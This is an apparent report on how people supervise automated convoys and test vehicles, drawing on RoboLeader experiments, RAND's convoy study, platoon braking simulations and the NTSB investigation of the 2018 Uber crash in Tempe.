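| Second experiment: right proposals refused | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
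| Second experiment: all errors, out of 18 | 4.75 | 4.70 | 4.60 |

Explanations made no significant difference to either kind of error this time. Without explanations, people approved only one wrong proposal on average, down from 3.25, but they also refused almost four right ones, so they made slightly more errors in total. Someone who approved every proposal would have made six errors.

Wright and colleagues convincingly attribute the extra refusals to the map, which showed one danger on the original route and two on the detour at each decision. People deciding whether to reject something look for reasons against it, and the detour now had more of them. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the two experiments directly. A convoy display could create the same problem if it had detailed reports about one road and few about another, because the better-known road would look more dangerous.

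Decisions also took longer with reasons, at about 12.5 seconds compared with 10.9 without. At 30 miles an hour (48 kilometres an hour), a convoy covers almost 170 metres in 12.5 seconds, so a real crew would need the proposal well before the junction. Participants who saw the ages detected about 40 threats, compared with 48 in the reason group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Workload ratings and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups.

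The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire on their potential for complacency. The scores predicted nothing of interest in the first experiment. In the second, people with high scores caught fewer of the wrong proposals, as one would expect, but they also refused more of the right ones and trusted RoboLeader less. Complacent people should refuse fewer of the right proposals and trust RoboLeader more. The high scorers may again have been people who did worse in general.

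### When a more reliable adviser makes checking worse

RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which left the supervisor plenty of errors to correct. If the software were better, a supervisor could easily do more harm than good. Let r be the share of proposals that are right, a the chance that the supervisor refuses a right one, and c the chance that the supervisor refuses a wrong one. The supervisor corrects more errors than they add only if

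c × (1 − r) > a × r

which is the same as

r < c ÷ (c + a)

In the first experiment, people given a reason refused 81 percent of the wrong proposals and 9 percent of the right ones. At those rates, their checking would have reduced the number of errors only if the adviser was right less than about 90 percent of the time (0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90). For people not given a reason, the limit was about 87 percent. In the second experiment, people refused far more of the right proposals, and the limit was only about 73 percent even for those given a reason.

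If the adviser were right 99 percent of the time and the supervisor behaved as the reason group did, then out of 1,000 proposals the supervisor would catch about eight of the ten wrong ones and refuse about 91 of the 990 right ones. This checking is worthwhile only if approving a wrong proposal does at least 11 times as much harm as refusing a right one. It might, if the wrong proposal leads into an ambush and the right one only saves ten minutes. For routine choices, the convoy would do better to follow the software.

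Real supervisors would probably refuse fewer proposals, right or wrong, as the software improved. They would do less harm by refusing good advice, but they would also catch fewer errors, as people tend to when automation seldom fails.

*Effects of Unreliable Automation and Individual Differences on Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which people managed four ground robots with a version of RoboLeader. The researchers set its recommendations to be right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent, RoboLeader was wrong far more often than a good follower truck fails.

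### Approving a proposal and noticing a fault

These experiments put the supervisor in the loop. The route changed only if the participant approved, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. If a participant did not acknowledge a proposal within 15 seconds, the convoy stayed on its original route, though everyone acknowledged in time. A crew on the loop would not be asked to approve changes, so it could let a wrong one through without making a decision.

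Wrong proposals were also frequent, about one every 15 minutes, and participants knew that RoboLeader made mistakes. The experiments therefore show how people judge advice they already have reason to doubt, but provide little evidence about whether they would keep checking after weeks without an error.

The researchers recruited the participants, whose average age was 21, from a university and its neighbourhood. Soldiers would know more about bombs and snipers and would care more about the outcome. They might also be more used to following recommendations on an official screen. Unlike the soldiers at Fort Bliss, the participants did not work in a moving vehicle.

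RoboLeader also proposed a detour at every danger marked on the map, so nobody had to notice a danger it had missed. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, such omissions were the harder kind of error to catch. A follower truck that drifts while its screen looks normal is also an error of omission.

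## Putting a person in every following vehicle

A soldier in the cab of a following truck can feel it drift off the road even when the lead crew's screen looks normal. In 2020 RAND advised the US Army to put one soldier in each follower until the automation improved. If the truck stops, the soldier is already at the wheel to deal with it. Riders are much less dependable in fast emergencies. When a line of automated cars braked hard in a US government simulator, about half of the drivers crashed unless their car both sounded an alarm and started braking by itself.

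### RAND's three convoys

RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), a press release, outlines a study led by the engineer Shawn McKay. The team compared three kinds of automated convoy with the Army's usual practice:

| Convoy | Who is in the trucks | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the leader and one soldier in the driver's seat of each follower | 28 percent |
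| Partially unmanned | A crew in the leader and nobody in the followers | 37 percent |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody | 78 percent |

In *Automating Army Convoys*, Choi quotes McKay on the change behind the 28 percent reduction: an Army cargo truck normally carries two soldiers, and automation could reduce this to one. If a convoy had only these trucks, the reduction would be 50 percent, so many of the soldiers RAND counted must ride in other vehicles, presumably lead trucks and escorts. Out of 100 soldiers, a reduction of 28 means that 56 ride in pairs in 28 of these trucks and 44 ride in other vehicles.

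By the same reasoning, emptying those 28 trucks would remove 56 soldiers. RAND's figure is a reduction of only 37, so the partially unmanned convoy apparently needs another 19 people. Some may crew extra lead trucks, and others may be spare drivers. If a follower cannot continue, a driver has to get out of an accompanying armoured vehicle and take the wheel, according to *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian staff college paper that draws on RAND's full report.

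By RAND's figures, riders add only nine people, raising the total from 63 to 72. The difference is proportionally much larger for the convoy of nine followers that Johnson and colleagues described as the Army's goal. Nine ordinary trucks behind an armoured vehicle with a crew of three would carry 21 people in all. With one rider in each truck, the total would be 12, and with empty trucks it would be three.

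Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* adds that RAND found a 38 percent gain in soldiers' productivity. This is probably the same saving expressed differently, because if 72 percent of the soldiers move the same cargo, each moves 1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39 times as much.

RAND's percentages are based on the number of soldiers, but the danger also depends on where they sit and for how long. Perry notes that riders spend the whole trip in trucks with little or no armour, which favours leaving the followers empty. But without riders, someone has to walk back to a stopped truck, which delays the convoy. The partially unmanned convoy carries 63 soldiers instead of 72, so its total hours of exposure are the same if its trip takes 14 percent longer (72 ÷ 63 = 1.14). On a four-hour trip, that is 34 minutes, or about seven five-minute halts.

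### Why RAND saw riders as a bridge

McKay thought automated trucks still needed a person to watch the road and take over. The technology had mostly been shown to work on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs, but an Army convoy might meet broken roads, open country, herds of animals and enemy fire. If one truck stopped at an obstacle it could not handle, the whole convoy would be vulnerable, whereas a rider could drive the truck around the obstacle.

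The case for riders is strongest when several trucks fail together. Perry warns that even friendly jammers could disable followers guided by satellite. Followers that track the leader by camera avoid this problem, but dust can hide the leader and vibration can send the trucks off course. If jamming stops nine followers, a rider in each can take the wheel within seconds, while a lead crew of three is too small to drive them all.

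RAND also wanted engineers to use the riders' experience when designing the version without riders. California's road agency took much the same approach, keeping a rider in its following crash-protection truck for 15 months of work on public roads before running it without one.

*Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, a page from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), reprints RAND's key findings. RAND judged the minimally manned convoy ready for cities and highways, and thought engineers could develop it for trails. It gave 2019 as the earliest date for highway convoys with uncrewed followers. The February 2020 press release said these were still several years away. That forecast was better, since the Army now hopes to get prototypes of its new trucks to a unit in spring 2027.

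RAND also expected automation to change the soldiers' work. Those who remained in the convoy might have more to think about, and lead crews might have more to manage if no one rode in the following trucks. The Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. It would still have to train those senior drivers, and riding in a following truck would at least let beginners learn how a truck behaves in the middle of a convoy.

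RAND saw the interface between soldier and truck as the main technical weakness in its proposal, and considered the arrangement's success highly dependent on designing it well. The truck has to show what its sensors have detected, give warnings through more than one sense, and communicate with the outside. Perry adds that a rider needs a more detailed display than a driver who climbs in only to rescue a stuck truck.

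### Emergency braking in a line of cars

The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2016), by Vaughan Inman, Steven Jackson and Brian Philips, describes two simulator experiments on people in automated following cars. The cars used radar and radio messages to keep a set gap in a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling close together. The system controlled the accelerator and brakes, and the driver steered.

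In the earlier experiment, a crash that participants could not see made the platoon brake hard. Five of 11 people driving without cruise control hit the car in front, compared with one of 12 whose car sounded an alarm and braked partly by itself. The researchers called this difference statistically reliable, but an exact test on such small groups gives p = 0.07. The comparison was also uneven, because the brake lights of the car ahead came on 1.9 seconds later than intended and the people without cruise control had no alarm to make up for it. Those drivers also had an extra display to look at.

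The later experiment separated the effects of the alarm and the braking. It had 112 participants aged 18 to 86, in four groups of 28. They travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) with a gap of 1.1 seconds, or 34 metres. After five minutes a car merged in front of the participant, making the participant fourth in a line of five. After about 20 minutes, a vehicle sped down a ramp ahead of the platoon and overturned, but the three cars in front hid this from the participant.

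The platoon's leader immediately braked at 1 g, which is about as hard as a car can brake. A tenth of a second later the cars behind it began to brake at 0.4 g, and after another second they also braked at 1 g. The participant's car never braked harder than 0.4 g by itself, so the participant had to supply the rest of the braking.

| What the participant's car did | Crashes, out of 28 | Average reaction time | Latest reaction that could avoid a crash |
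|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed at 0.2 g, no alarm (ordinary adaptive cruise control) | 15 | 2.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Sounded an alarm, no braking | 15 | 1.9 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Braked at 0.4 g, no alarm | 14 | 3.0 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Braked at 0.4 g and sounded an alarm | 4 | 2.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

The reaction times come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), which summarizes the whole series. They are measured from the moment the leader braked. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the participant brakes at 1 g.

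Take the car with only an alarm. The car ahead needs about 68 metres to stop, and the gap adds 34, so the participant has 102 metres. Braking at 1 g from 70 mph (31.3 metres a second) takes

31.3² ÷ (2 × 9.8) = 50 m

which leaves 52 metres, or 1.7 seconds, in which to react. The tenth of a second before the car ahead began braking brings this to 1.8 seconds. People in this group were the quickest to react, but their average of 1.9 seconds was still slightly too slow. Nine of them were braking less hard than the car ahead when they hit it.

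Automatic braking at 0.4 g roughly doubles the time available. But people who had it without an alarm reacted more slowly, and three never reacted. Few people brake at full force immediately, so the real limit was shorter than 3.7 seconds. By the researchers' measure, the group with braking alone was on average a tenth of a second too late. People who also had an alarm reacted sooner and had 0.6 seconds to spare. Only the combination gave a clear benefit, because the alarm alone left too little time and people with braking alone reacted too slowly to use the extra time.

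The researchers suggested that people without an alarm felt the car braking and trusted it until it was too late. Another explanation is that the braking hid the danger. For the first second, the participant's car slowed at the same rate as the one ahead, so the gap did not shrink until the car ahead braked harder. Counted from that moment, people with braking but no alarm took about 1.9 seconds to react, compared with 2.3 seconds for those with ordinary cruise control. But the brake lights ahead were on from the start, and the researchers' explanation better fits the three people who never reacted.

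Even with both aids, four people in 28 crashed, and with such a small group the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 32 percent. If nine riders each had a one-in-seven chance of crashing, the chance that at least one would crash is

1 − (6/7)⁹ = 75 percent

Cargo trucks would usually be going slower, but this is still a strong reason to let each follower brake as hard as the truck ahead rather than leave part of the braking to its rider.

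### A display that calmed people down

RAND wanted the truck to show its rider more of what it was doing. Hager, Sabry and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (2026). Fifty people sat in a moving simulator of a car that followed another at 80 kilometres an hour, 10 metres behind, much like the trucks in Japan. At a random point the lead car braked and the link between the cars broke, so the participant had to take over. In half the runs a display showed whether the cars were connected and how far apart they were.

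Without the display, people intervened about 80 percent more often while the automation was still working normally. The display did not make them significantly faster or safer once the lead car braked. They crashed in about 39 percent of runs with the display and 22 percent without it, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

If the difference is real, the extra interventions may have been useful. People often stepped in because they felt too close, and dropping back gave them more time. People reassured by the display would have stayed at 10 metres. At that distance, if the car ahead brakes hard and the following car does not brake, they collide 1.8 seconds after the braking starts.

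The reaction-time result is weak evidence about people at that distance, because Hager and colleagues included only runs in which the participant was at least two seconds behind when the lead car braked. At 80 kilometres an hour, two seconds is 44 metres, so these participants had already dropped well back. An army testing a new display should therefore not treat fewer takeovers as proof of better supervision.

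### What each person can see and do

A rider can see the edge of the lane, hear a failing engine and feel a sticking brake. By 2018, Oshkosh's kit for Army trucks also had cameras facing in every direction and a bird's-eye view for manoeuvring, according to C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018). But the rider's forward view is mostly the back of another truck, so the lead driver will see a blocked road first. One remedy is to send the rider live video from the lead truck. Hager and colleagues cite research in which such a view kept drivers steadier at short gaps.

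The rider can steer a truck that is going off course, while a lead crew can usually do little more than stop it. This helps less at higher speeds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, puts the average time to take control at 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 10 mph (16 kilometres an hour), a truck heading one degree off course takes 7.7 seconds to drift 0.6 metres, so an average rider would have five seconds to spare. At 40 mph (64 kilometres an hour), the same drift takes 1.9 seconds, so an average rider would take control too late.

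Even the average takeover time may underestimate how long a rider would need. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which people needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Researchers usually time a takeover from the moment the vehicle alerts the driver to take control. A truck that has not detected its own fault gives no alert, so the rider also needs time to notice the fault.

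### A longer wait for each rider

If nine followers met the Army's reliability target, a lead crew travelling at 30 mph would see a serious fault about once every 56 hours. A rider watching only one truck would see one every 500 hours, or once in 29 runs of 17 hours each. The rider's job would therefore be simpler than the lead crew's but much more boring.

Hager and colleagues cite research showing that partial automation increases the work of supervising, while higher levels of automation make drivers sleepier and less alert. An ordinary Army truck has a second soldier who can talk to the driver and notice if they nod off. RAND's rider would sit alone. A safety rider's failure to watch the road contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018. The lead crew could call each rider by radio every few minutes, but a person can answer without looking at the road.

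The job would be less boring if the rider had other things to do. Perry describes a rider who watches the truck's condition and the tactical situation, which would include looking for threats. But people in the laboratory were much worse at monitoring when they had other tasks, so a rider who spends the trip searching the roadside for bombs may be a useful lookout but will be slower to notice the truck drifting.

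Unlike a lead crew, riders can switch off the automation and drive by hand for ten minutes in every hour without leaving eight other trucks unwatched. This should improve their monitoring, as it did in the laboratory, and keep their driving skills fresh.

### Deciding when to take the riders out

RAND's argument for riders rests mainly on cases where a truck stops and a response within half a minute is fast enough. The simulator experiments concern emergencies that are over in three or four seconds. Both can be right, and together they suggest that the Army should leave sudden braking to the trucks and use riders for stops, lost signals and slow drifts.

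The lead crew would also have to manage those faults once the riders were gone, and the Army could use the riders to test whether the crew can. Each truck would record when its rider took over, and the lead crew, without hearing from the riders, would report every fault it noticed. If riders took over 40 times and the lead crew noticed only ten of those faults in time, the convoy would not be ready to run without riders. The test would probably underrate the lead crew, who might watch less closely knowing that each truck had a rider.

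The Army would need 45,000 miles without a serious fault to show that its trucks met the reliability target, and riders would also make those miles safer to collect. Nine followers on 100-mile trips would cover that distance in 50 trips. RAND warned that pressure to use automated trucks might build before the Army had solved their problems, so the Army would do well to decide before the first trip how many trips to run and how many missed faults to accept.

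## The 2018 crash of a supervised test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash involved a single car with an operator in the driver's seat, but it is relevant to convoys because the car's cameras and computers recorded in detail what a person monitoring an automated vehicle did before a fatal failure.

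The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was a safety rider. Uber required her to watch the road and the car, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. Most of what follows comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

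### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with lidar, radar and cameras. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Herzberg was crossing from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
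| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and treats her as stationary | |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts again that she will travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
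| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her, and holds back braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked them continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. For more than four seconds, the sensors tracked her but the system did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

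### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. They also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system then sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

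The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. When it began, the car was 22.3 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres a second. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 metres a second

or about 17 mph. But the limit on build-up meant that the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that strength, which was more time than the car had. Without the delay, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The late recognition and the gentle build-up did more harm.

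The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

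### How much time an attentive operator had

Uber's dashboard video makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer driving the car towards a colleague with a bicycle saw the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so Vasquez would probably not have seen Herzberg from that far away.

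The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This seems to subtract the time needed to stop from the time left, which is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to cover the distance. The car needed about 73 feet to stop from 65.7 feet a second, so the operator had

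(243 − 73) ÷ 65.7 = 2.6 seconds

to react, slightly less than the 2.72-second average for takeovers. An operator with a foot already above the brake had a good chance of stopping, and an average one would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed, if at all.

### What the operator was doing

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 of the 39 minutes before the crash. Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it.

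Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded because the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to an alert even on a night when she was watching television. Alerts like that may teach operators to expect a warning whenever they need to take over.

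The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after 73 trips, but watching television also clearly broke Uber's rules, and some people would do it in any quiet job. Video of her earlier trips might have shown whether she paid less attention as she gained experience, but investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed it.

Other operators broke the rule too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video and caught 18 operators using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher.

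### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat alongside and logged events on a laptop. That autumn, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said the new tablet had made logging simple enough, and the change let it run more cars.

The NTSB found that going from two operators to one gave the remaining operator more to do and left no one else in the car to spot a hazard or remind the operator to watch the road. The change also weakened one of Uber's few checks on its operators. The company encouraged them to report each other's violations, but an operator working alone had no colleague there to see one.

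Uber's test division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The company filmed its operators but seldom checked the video to see whether they were paying attention. Transport Topics (2019) quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the failures of the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem".

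Even so, the board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine.

### Recommendations and changes

The board asked the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to check that their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It also asked the association of state motor-vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety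 management system. None of the recommendations required a second operator or a particular kind of camera.

Uber had already changed its testing practices by then. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45. A new camera sounded a chime if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It had previously allowed ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half.

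The engineers removed the one-second delay, let braking force build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The system now kept its record of an object's movements when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to save Herzberg without the operator's help.

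### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

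Vasquez was responsible for watching the road, but she did not decide to work without a second operator or program the car to delay braking. Her conviction does not correct similar decisions at other companies.

### What regulators require now

After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance for companies that wanted a state testing permit. To test above 25 mph, they had to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one by late 2019, and all of them used two operators.

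On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that opened its roads to automated heavy trucks. A company must first test with a safety driver for 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 miles with heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). At an average of 50 mph, safety drivers would spend 10,000 hours monitoring automated driving to complete the 500,000 miles.

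California's earlier rule, *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* in the California Code of Regulations, required drivers to be either in physical control or "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations". The new wording, in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), requires them to have situational awareness and be able to take over immediately. This better describes what a supervisor needs, but it is harder to enforce, because an inspector can see from a video whether a driver is facing the road but not whether the driver understands what the car is about to do.

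The sections on test drivers require training in the system's limits and in recovering from dangerous situations, but they do not require a camera or a second operator. Drivers testing heavy trucks must obey the usual limits on truckers' hours, which under federal rules allow 11 hours of driving in a shift, nearly three times Uber's limit after the crash. Companies must assess the risk of fatigue for remote drivers, but the sections on test drivers contain no similar requirement.

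California has also stopped asking companies to report every time a driver or the system switches off the automation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that these reports gave little insight into safety, and that companies must now report takeovers prompted by system failures. The old count could make a cautious company with attentive drivers look worse than a careless one, but without it, outsiders will know less about how often supervisors step in as a precaution.

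Trucking Dive reported in 2026 that Texas, Arizona and Michigan already allowed automated trucks to deliver freight with no safety driver aboard.

### Whether cameras or shorter shifts would have helped

The NTSB thought the second operator and the new camera began to fix Uber's oversight, but it did not test whether either made operators more attentive. The crash record allows a rough estimate of how much these two measures could have helped that night.

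If the chime had sounded after Vasquez had looked away for three seconds, she would have heard it three seconds before the impact. She would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake hard enough to stop, which was possible but would have left little margin. With a five-second threshold, the chime would have sounded just as she looked up anyway.

The camera would have been more useful earlier. A three-second chime would have sounded up to seven times in the last three minutes, and her supervisor would probably have received reports from previous shifts too. Those reports would have helped only if someone acted on them, which Uber had failed to do with its earlier cameras. As in the laboratory, a person can also look in the right direction without taking anything in.

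Shorter shifts would not have prevented this crash. Vasquez had been driving or monitoring for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Uber's new break after two hours might help tired operators later in a shift. But with two trained operators in the car, swapping seats every half hour would better fit the laboratory evidence on long watches.

### What applies to a lead crew

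A truck commander who supervises reliable followers would have the same long, uneventful watch as Vasquez, and would draw the same wrong conclusion that looking away is safe. Nothing happened when she looked away for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, and a commander who neglects the screen for a minute will nearly always find the trucks still in line.

Late alerts would be a bigger problem in a convoy. Vasquez was supervising one car and could brake it directly, while a lead crew would first have to work out which follower needed attention. The system's repeated reclassification was a sign, several seconds before the alert, that it could not reliably identify what was ahead. A follower should slow down automatically when this happens and show the crew the reason. It would sometimes slow unnecessarily, but this would disrupt the crew much less than a full stop.

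Responsibility was also unclear in practice, even though Uber's rules assigned it to the operator. Uber had designed the car to leave hard braking to Vasquez, who was relying on the car to watch the road. In a lead vehicle, the driver and the commander may also each assume that the other is checking the followers. The crew therefore needs to agree before departure who will watch them, and who will take over when that person is on the radio.

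Other parts of the case do not apply to a convoy. Vasquez had no driving to do and filled the time with television. A lead driver who did that would soon run off the road, so legitimate work such as steering and checking traffic is more likely to draw the driver's attention away from the followers. Banning phones would not solve that, and a camera like Uber's would not help much. It would give no warning when a driver watched the road and ignored the followers, and it would sound a chime when a commander watched them on the screen.

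The lead crew also sees the road before the followers reach it. This helps them warn of a pothole, but it helps less with a person on foot, who can move into the lane after the leader passes. At 45 mph, a follower 50 metres back passes each point about 2.5 seconds after the leader. Herzberg was still in the next lane 2.5 seconds before the impact, so a leader could have passed her safely and a follower could have hit her. To prevent that, the crew would have had to notice her and immediately think of the truck behind.

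After that, they would have had to rely on the follower's camera. Herzberg became visible in Uber's video only about two seconds before the impact. At that speed, a car had to start braking within 0.8 seconds of that moment to stop in time. Vasquez could have seen her much earlier by looking through the windscreen, but an uncrewed follower has nobody in the cab to do that.
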